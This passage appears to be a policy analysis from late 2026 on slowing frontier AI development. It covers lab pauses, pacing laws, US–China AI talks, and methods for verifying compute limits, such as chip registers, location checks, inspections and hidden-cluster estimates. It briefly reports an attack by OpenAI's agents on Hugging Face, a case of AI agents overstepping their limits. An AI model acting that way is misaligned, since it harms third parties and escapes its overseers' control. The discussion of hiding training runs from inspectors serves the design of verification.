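Investors haven't punished caution so far. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's November announcement. But this is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading, the delay was short, and the shares had been unusually low the week before. A pause that left a rival with a clearly better model for half a year would be a much harder test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to think public shareholders would make safety decisions harder. He said OpenAI would put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions",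 though Basu reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

The companies have kept releasing models and products. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was one of several industry leaders who endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, according to Parekh. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, by Artificial Analysis's count. OpenAI released a large set of new products for autonomous AI during its September pause, and by November it was selling an updated version of Astra, the model it had worried about in August.

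Nolan reports that several prominent AI safety researchers who once counted Anthropic as an ally have broken with it, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic races toward superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that its rivals then copy both the racing and the safety practices.

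### Limits that would bind everyone

A company is less afraid of slowing down if its competitors have to slow down too, and both Amodei and OpenAI have proposed ways of arranging this.

Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments when training starts, outside testing, and embedded evaluators. He also wants a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which no company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An expert agency could lengthen this period. By the formula above, a 90-day wait sets a company back 15 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and 45 days if it doubles the speed. The rule would therefore slow companies most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when the danger is greatest. He also wants capability thresholds that would block training or release unless safety had kept up.

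OpenAI has proposed something similar but vaguer. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers having to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The essay also says it is "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, thought the essay was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title). He has a point, because an evolving limit restrains a company only if someone outside the company decides when to change it.

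OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring how close a model is to a limit by how well it predicts the next token of a text, which is what it learns to do in pretraining. The model's loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. A lab might promise, for example, not to train a model with a perplexity below 6 until it could monitor its models well enough.

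Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss covers only pretraining. Models learn much of their skill at science and coding later, through reinforcement learning. A lab could keep to the perplexity limit and put its extra compute into reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI had paused in August. Still, each company has now published figures that labs rarely share, which is a real step toward limits that others could check.

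American companies may each decide to slow down, but competition law can make it illegal for rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in a September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Most antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

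The law is a good reason for the companies not to sign a private agreement. But it doesn't excuse them from slowing down separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic have shown, and it wouldn't apply to limits that Congress imposed. The law may also help explain why Pachocki proposed that each lab adopt the limits individually.

### What Washington has done

President Trump has ruled out a general slowdown. In late September, just after agreeing with Xi to share information about AI dangers, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said those who wanted it to brake were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he refused again a few days later.

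His alternative is self-regulation. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

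The accord does not set a pace for AI development. It could become more useful if it became legally binding, which the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mandatory audits would at least show which companies had kept their promises.

The US government can act quickly against a particular model. In June, its orders made two models unavailable for 18 days. But a slowdown would have to stop developers from training better models, and withdrawing a finished model doesn't do that by itself.

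Congress may be more willing than Trump to slow down, particularly after Democratic gains in the November midterm elections. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by December 4, according to Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to pacing AI development because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If it passed in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, well after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

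None of the three proposals is law. Trump could veto any of them, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. States can act sooner and have led AI regulation so far, which is one reason Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

### Whether China's position affected these decisions

If a lead over China is what allows Americans to slow down, its size should have influenced the decisions of 2026. There is little sign of this at OpenAI. In its August statement, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in its own research, and didn't mention China. The timing also counts against the idea, because OpenAI paused after Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in mid-July and some people had concluded that the American lead had almost vanished.

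Anthropic's delay fits better with the idea that companies would use a lead to slow down, because Amodei compared its length with the lead over China. Mowshowitz reads Amodei's November essay as also arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The essay adds that the country has other ways of holding China back, including three chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI worry less about Chinese competitors now that they have made distillation harder and their own research has sped up. That guess is consistent with the forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

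The evidence doesn't show that the lead caused the delay. Anthropic was also reacting to months of accidents across the industry and to faster self-improvement. Better protection for model weights would be worth having even if China were level with the US, though a company might then have felt it couldn't wait for that protection.

The size of the US lead seems to make little difference to whether Washington would slow down. A politician who doesn't want to slow down can cite either a small lead or a large one. When DeepSeek's R1 made the lead look small in January 2025, Sacks took it as proof that Trump had been right to loosen regulation. In September 2026, Trump believed the lead was large and treated that as a reason to keep going.

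### Whether a bigger lead would help

Supporters of chip controls expect a longer lead to make slowing down more likely, because the US would risk less by doing so. But a longer lead could also make slowing down less likely. A government that feels comfortably ahead may see no need for new laws or an agreement with Beijing, and companies may assume they can address safety later.

How much a lead helps safety depends on how many months of it US companies and the government spend on safety. If they have a six-month lead and spend 10% of it on safety, they spend 0.6 months. If export controls double the lead but the share falls to 5%, they still spend 0.6 months, so the controls add no time for safety. Doubling the lead helps only if complacency cuts the share by less than half.

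The pauses so far suggest that neither effect is very strong yet. They lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, while even cautious estimates of the US lead over China were around four months. The companies could have paused longer without letting China overtake them. They had more reason to worry about one another, and a bigger lead over China wouldn't change that.

Chip controls would matter more in a long pause. If a serious accident persuaded the companies or Congress that they needed a year to fix something, a six-month lead would run out halfway through. Opponents would then have a strong argument for resuming, and chip controls that had added six months to the lead would matter a great deal. The same is true of a law that slowed every company for years. So the controls are probably worth less for the small voluntary delays of 2026 than for a large slowdown that Americans have not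 yet agreed to. If such a slowdown is likely after an accident, the controls deserve considerable credit for making it possible.

### Observations that should change the estimate

The first test comes in January 2027. If Anthropic extends its delay because it hasn't met its own standards, while OpenAI and Google continue training, the estimated share of a lead that companies will spend on safety should rise. If Anthropic starts on time and the embedded evaluators confirm that it has met its standards, the estimate should rise slightly. If it starts on time without having met them, that would suggest it was unwilling to lose more than six weeks.

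Anthropic's 14-day wait will be harder to keep when a rival has just released a better model. Its promises deserve more trust if it keeps the wait then, or lengthens it toward the 60 days it recommends for others, and less if it quietly ends the experiment. OpenAI and Google adopting the same wait would be an even better sign, because overlapping delays would slow frontier AI development in the US as a whole.

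A court decision on the antitrust suit matters mainly for limits that companies adopt jointly. If the suit fails, or regulators explain which safety agreements they would accept, companies will no longer be able to cite antitrust risk, their strongest argument against coordinating.

If Congress passed an enforceable limit on the pace of AI development with substantial Republican support, that would raise the estimate more than any company promise would, especially if the limit took effect within months. If the new Congress passes only audit and reporting rules, pacing will remain voluntary. Trump's reaction to another serious accident would also be informative, because the accidents of 2026 influenced the companies much more than they influenced him.

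The most direct test of the case for controls would come if the American lead grew. If the rules on remote access and distillation leave China a year behind by late 2027 and American delays still last only a few weeks, a longer lead is not making companies more careful, and the argument that controls buy time for safety should be considered much weaker. If companies or legislators instead cite the wider gap when they agree to longer delays, the argument gains support. A new Chinese model that nearly closed the gap would also test the argument, because companies that dropped their delays in response would show that the lead had mattered.

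## Whether a US–China agreement could be reached and checked

A slowdown of a year or more would probably outlast the American lead, so China would have to slow down too. The two governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026 and agreed on some small steps, but neither proposed a slowdown.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at a May summit to start official talks on AI, the first under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials discussed AI in September during wider trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

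Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Nobody outside the talks knows, for example, whether Washington would have had to report the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

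The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but they aren't specifically about superintelligence. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said China had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The two versions quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise almost identical.

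China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives Beijing's full list of summit results. AI is seventh of the eight, and the list doesn't mention chips, an AI slowdown or inspections. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

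Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 11 that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Eight days later, Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

Bessent gave the clearest description of a guardrail, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the official Chinese account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, doesn't mention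 a military agreement. It reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. The word "involved" is also vague enough that it arguably covers an officer who approves an AI's plan in two seconds, and nobody has explained how either country would check that the other was keeping the promise.

### Whether either government wants a slowdown

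When American AI executives called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes this partly to Beijing's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. Singer thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. But so far, even the Party journal *Qiushi*'s warning about an intelligence explosion has come without a call to slow down.

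Trump is no keener on an agreement. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi sounds more cooperative, but he risks little by calling for coordination while Trump is certain to refuse.

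The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that keeping AI under control requires time more than chips, energy or money, and that the two countries could create that time together. This idea now has more support among American AI companies than in either government. *AI 2040* put the chance of something like Plan A, a verified international slowdown, at 5–20%, and the summits fit the lower half of that range better. A serious accident could change this quickly, and officials could then at least start from the dialogue.

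### Whether the chip controls helped or hindered

The United States and China announced no deal on chips at the September summit in Washington or the November summit in Shenzhen. After the May summit, they had set up a Board of Trade to negotiate over "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says this seems to leave advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room". According to Bessent, Trump took a "very firm line" in Shenzhen and the H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence. So Washington doesn't seem to have offered better chips in return for safety commitments.

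The threat of new controls may have helped keep Beijing talking. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. But according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators mostly expected further controls to push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency, the response that would make the controls least useful for bargaining.

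Washington tightened the controls by announcing its rule on remote access only days before the November meeting in Shenzhen. The talks went ahead, and Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument that the controls destroy trust. It isn't evidence that Beijing would accept a slowdown under the same conditions, because China gives up almost nothing by talking. The effects may also take time to appear. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip curbs to test the détente, and the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

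The controls therefore seem to have had little effect on AI safety diplomacy in 2026. Washington has no reason to trade them for a slowdown it doesn't want. Marsh argues that controls help a deal if Beijing is the reluctant side and hurt it if Washington is. For now both are reluctant, though Trump has refused more openly than Beijing has.

### What an agreement would limit

Leicht says "pacing" could restrict what models can do, how developers use their compute, or how they divide resources between running current models and building new ones. A limit on training compute is the easiest to check, because training needs physical chips and a lot of electricity.

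The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted such an agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban research that leads toward superintelligence and training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than GPT-4 probably took. It would track AI chips, check what they were used for, and monitor clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. MIRI thinks the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. But it also thinks that the political will doesn't exist and that better methods of building AI could make the limits less effective.

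The training compute of a typical language model is roughly

**6 × number of weights × number of tokens.**

A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times MIRI's limit. Inspectors could also calculate the figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. If a developer declares a small model but its chips ran at full speed for three months, the developer has to explain what the chips were doing.

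The table compares five ways of checking a limit like this.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Ready? | How intrusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many chips each country should have | Smuggled chips and secret production | Mostly, for new Nvidia chips | Moderately |
| Location checks | Registered chips that have moved | Chips that are offline or lack the feature | Nearly, for recent Nvidia chips | Slightly, unless the chip can be disabled |
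| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Small, buried or scattered clusters | Yes | Hardly, unless inspectors need grid records |
| Inspections | Missing chips and false declarations | Sites nobody suspects | Yes, if governments allow them | Very |
| Checking computations | Forbidden training at a known site | Everything at a secret site | No | Depends on the design |

### Counting chips from factory to data centre

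TSMC knows how many chips it makes for Nvidia, and Nvidia and the server makers know where they first ship them. An agreement could require every chip to be entered in a shared register when it leaves the factory, and its owner to report each sale until the chip is destroyed. For new Nvidia chips, this mostly means combining information that companies already have, though they would dislike revealing their customers to rivals.

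Chinese production would be harder to count, because the number of working chips depends on the factory's yield. If a factory starts making 6 million chips and reports that 20% of them (1.2 million) work, but the true yield is 21%, it has 60,000 unreported chips. To catch this, inspectors would have to watch the testing line or count the rejects, and either would reveal a good deal about Chinese manufacturing.

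As a second check, inspectors can compare the number of AI chips a country reports with the high-bandwidth memory it has made or imported, since each chip needs a known number of memory stacks. A factory hiding chips would then have to hide memory too, which is often made by a different company.

A register that starts in 2027 would not include the chips that people already own. Nanos and colleagues estimate that about a million restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An agreement might need an amnesty so that owners could declare these chips without losing them. American officials who had spent years chasing the chips would find this hard to accept, but an amnesty would be the quickest way to make the register's count useful.

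### Checking where a chip is

A server in a known place can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a server there could confirm that a chip had not gone to the mainland.

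A slow answer proves much less, because congested networks also cause delays. A smuggler can also keep the chip off the internet. The seller would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was or whether it had broken. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else.

The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in 2025 would give the Commerce Department six months after passage to require location checks on controlled chips. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with. The bill is not yet law, but Nvidia has already developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays.

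The US wants location checks to enforce its own export controls, so the checks are less attractive to China as a basis for an agreement. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, partly because American politicians had called for tracking. China might accept location checks if both countries used them, engineers from both could examine the design, and nobody could use the feature to switch a chip off. Even then, the checks wouldn't cover Huawei's chips unless Huawei built in something similar.

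### Finding large sites from outside

A data centre with 100,000 chips needs about 150 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Such a site has a large electricity connection, a lot of cooling equipment and usually rows of backup generators. Satellites can photograph all of these during construction and detect some of the waste heat once the site is running. Both countries already have these satellites and don't need permission to use them.

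Satellite images can't show what the chips are doing, and they are much less useful for small clusters. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs 15 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. At an aluminium smelter that uses 800 megawatts, it would add less than 2% to the site's electricity use.

A developer could also try to hide a training run by dividing it among several sites. This makes training less efficient because the chips wait longer for data from one another, but Moonshot reportedly linked servers in different data centres to train Kimi K3. China's planned national computing network would make such links more common, and the added legitimate traffic would make a secret run harder to detect. Grid records could help inspectors find unexplained electricity use at small sites, but a government could falsify those too.

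### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can check the register by visiting declared sites and looking for a random sample of the registered chips. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, the chance that a check of *n* chips finds at least one missing is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*. Checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance, whether the register contains 100,000 chips or 10 million. A small team could therefore make it risky to remove chips from declared sites, if the team chose the sample itself and the owner couldn't move replacements in before the check.

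AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes going further and placing inspectors permanently inside labs and data centres, as regulators do in banks and nuclear power plants. Inspectors could question employees, examine hardware and use AI agents to search company data for possible violations. The article compares starting an unapproved training run under these conditions to taking off without an air-traffic controller noticing.

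That seems right for declared sites with honest records. But inspectors can't inspect a data centre they don't know about, so the agreement would also have to let them visit suspicious sites at short notice. Governments will resist this most at military bases, which are also good places to hide chips. An AI agent that searches a company's files can miss a project whose staff keep it off the network.

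Inspectors from a rival country could also steal the methods and weights they were there to monitor. American labs that are trying to keep out Chinese spies would have to admit Chinese officials. Inspectors from neutral countries would reduce the problem a little. The evaluators that Anthropic has embedded could show how much access inspectors need, but access is much easier to arrange when a company invites its own evaluators than when a government distrusts the inspectors.

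### Checking what a cluster has computed

A developer could prove what its chips had been doing by letting inspectors repeat small parts of the work.

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so it can't alter the copies later without being caught.
2. The inspectors pick some of the intervals at random.
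3. A computer that both sides trust starts from the saved copy and repeats the training for each chosen interval.
4. If the result doesn't match the next saved copy, the developer has to explain why.

If a developer used a tenth of the intervals for a forbidden run and faked the records for them, repeating 30 intervals chosen at random would have a 96% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9³⁰). Repeating 30 out of several thousand intervals would use well under 1% of the original compute.

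The difficulties are mostly practical. Chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to allow small differences, which a clever cheater might exploit. The trusted computer also has to load the model, which exposes the model's weights to whoever controls the computer. A sealed facility that reports only whether the results match might solve this, but the two governments would first have to agree on hardware that neither could have sabotaged.

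Another approach is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a model for users mostly need to communicate within small groups. A data centre with slow links between the groups could run chatbots but would struggle to train a frontier model.

Reinforcement learning weakens this approach because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving users, and updates its weights less often than in pretraining. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore be easier to check than a limit on both, but it would leave the loophole that Kaplan found in limits based on perplexity.

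AI Frontiers says a slowdown could start whenever politicians want one, while Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. These claims are mostly about different things, since simple inspections could begin soon but nobody has a tested way to check a frontier training run without exposing secrets. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development.

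The US and China could work together on verification tools before they agree on any limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification as one of the more suitable subjects for joint research, because the research needn't make either country's models more capable.

### A hidden cluster

Suppose China and the United States agree to limit training runs, and one of them secretly keeps 10,000 chips as fast as an H200. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the cluster achieves 40% of that speed, it completes

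10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 = 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day.

It would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in about three days and a looser limit of 10²⁶ in about 290 days. The looser limit is roughly five times what GPT-4 is thought to have needed.

**Time a hidden cluster needs to reach a limit (illustrative)**

| Hidden chips | Power needed | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
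| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

The clusters that satellites can find most easily would break the looser limit in a month. A cluster of 1,000 chips would be very hard to find but would take eight years to reach that limit, so the difficult cases are the clusters between these sizes.

An agreement has to expose a violation before the violator gets a dangerous model, and early enough for the other side to respond, but it doesn't have to prevent every violation. If inspectors, satellites and informers together had a 10% chance each month of finding the 10,000-chip cluster, they would have a 63% chance of finding it within 290 days. At 3% a month, the chance would fall to 25%.

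The cluster could pass MIRI's much lower limit of 10²⁴ operations over a weekend, but the resulting model would be weaker than many that already exist. If danger began at 10²⁶, the cheat would have to keep running the cluster for most of a year after breaking the rule. A low limit would also make any large cluster suspicious in itself. At the same efficiency, 16 chips would take five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so letting people own that many without monitoring is fairly safe.

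The example assumes that the cheat trains a model from scratch. But many powerful models already exist, and anyone can download the weights of some of them. A secret project could start with an existing model and spend all its compute on improving it. An agreement made in 2027 would therefore give less warning than the table suggests, and one made in 2030 would probably give even less.

### How chip controls affect the count

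Strict controls leave China with fewer chips to count, but they also encourage people to hide chips. The number of chips inspectors could miss is the size of the stock multiplied by the uncertainty in the count. If China had 5 million AI chips and inspectors could count them to within 10%, they could miss up to 500,000. Controls that halved the stock without making the count less accurate would reduce this to 250,000. But if smuggling and secretive domestic production raised the uncertainty to 30%, inspectors could miss up to 750,000 chips in the smaller stock.

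In this example, controls that halve the stock make checking easier as long as the uncertainty less than doubles. The effect probably depends on the type of control. The remote-access rule gives data-centre companies a reason to find out which Chinese companies use their chips, and those chips are in countries such as Malaysia, where inspectors may be more welcome than in China. A ban on chip sales leaves buyers with smuggled chips, which have no accurate paperwork, or Huawei's, which only Chinese companies can count.

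Selling China chips with built-in verification, as Marsh suggests, would reduce the uncertainty but also increase China's stock of chips. The plan also depends on China wanting them. Beijing has left most of the approved H200s in Hong Kong, and it would probably be even more suspicious of chips designed to report on their owners.

China would also have to check the United States, which would be harder. If the United States had nine times as much compute, a 1% error in the American count would miss as much compute as a 9% error in the Chinese count. The compute advantage that might persuade Beijing to negotiate would therefore also make American promises harder to check. American companies would have to accept very precise counts, and perhaps more inspections than Chinese companies, although Washington tends to discuss verification as something to impose on China.

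### Limits on algorithms and AI-run research

A compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, then a year from now the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation model in about 72 days, and a year later in about 18. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the search for better methods.

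A ban on research into better AI methods would be far harder to check than a limit on compute, because a new method may be a few pages of mathematics that someone can memorize. MIRI would combine legal bans with measures such as interviewing researchers, tracking where well-known ones work, and protecting whistleblowers. These measures might stop a large public laboratory from working openly on forbidden methods, but they wouldn't reliably detect a dozen people working secretly in a government building.

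Counting chips accurately would probably limit secret research more if AIs do it than if people do, because AIs need chips to run. On Cotra's assumptions, a secret project with equally good people but 1% of a leading lab's compute would work about 10% as fast as the lab if people did the research in both, and only 1% as fast if AIs did.

At declared sites, though, inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from other work. An AI agent that fixes bugs for a bank and one that speeds up training software may look identical from outside. Inspectors would need to examine what the agents were doing, perhaps with the help of another AI, which companies would be reluctant to allow. A rule like Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would keep new models out of research on their successors, has the same problem. An agreement could instead cap the total compute each lab uses for research of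 any kind. This would slow some safety research too, but inspectors would mainly have to distinguish research from serving customers.

### Signs that a checked agreement is becoming more likely

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. If they define which AI incidents each country must report, the dialogue will have begun to produce obligations. An announcement of joint work on verification would raise the estimated chance of an agreement more, because neither government needs verification tools just to exchange views. Another statement about human control should hardly change that estimate.

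The trade truce expires on January 10, which will test whether the AI talks depend on good trade relations. If the truce collapses and the talks continue, the case that chip controls undermine cooperation becomes weaker. If Beijing suspends the talks and cites the remote-access rule as the reason, that case becomes stronger, though Beijing might be using the rule as an excuse.

The first serious incident after the channel opens will also help show whether such a treaty is feasible. If it happens at an American company and Washington reports it promptly, that would show Beijing that Washington will share embarrassing information, and the same applies in reverse. If either government learns of the other's accident from the news, a treaty that depends on honest declarations should look less likely.

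The most useful technical demonstration would be a trial in which one team hides a forbidden training run in a real data centre and another tries to find it. If the inspectors succeeded repeatedly without seeing the model's weights, a deal would depend much less on trust. A trial between two American companies would be a reasonable start, but one with Chinese engineers would be much more useful. If developers learn to train frontier models efficiently across dozens of small sites, satellites and electricity records will be less useful for detecting training runs, and estimates of how well anyone could check a limit should fall.

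If the Chip Security Act passes, Beijing's response will show whether location checks on chips can serve both countries. If the Chinese government allows companies to buy chips with these checks, and they do, that would be a good sign for efforts to count chips. If it bans them, more of China's compute would be in smuggled and domestic hardware, and any later agreement would be harder to check.
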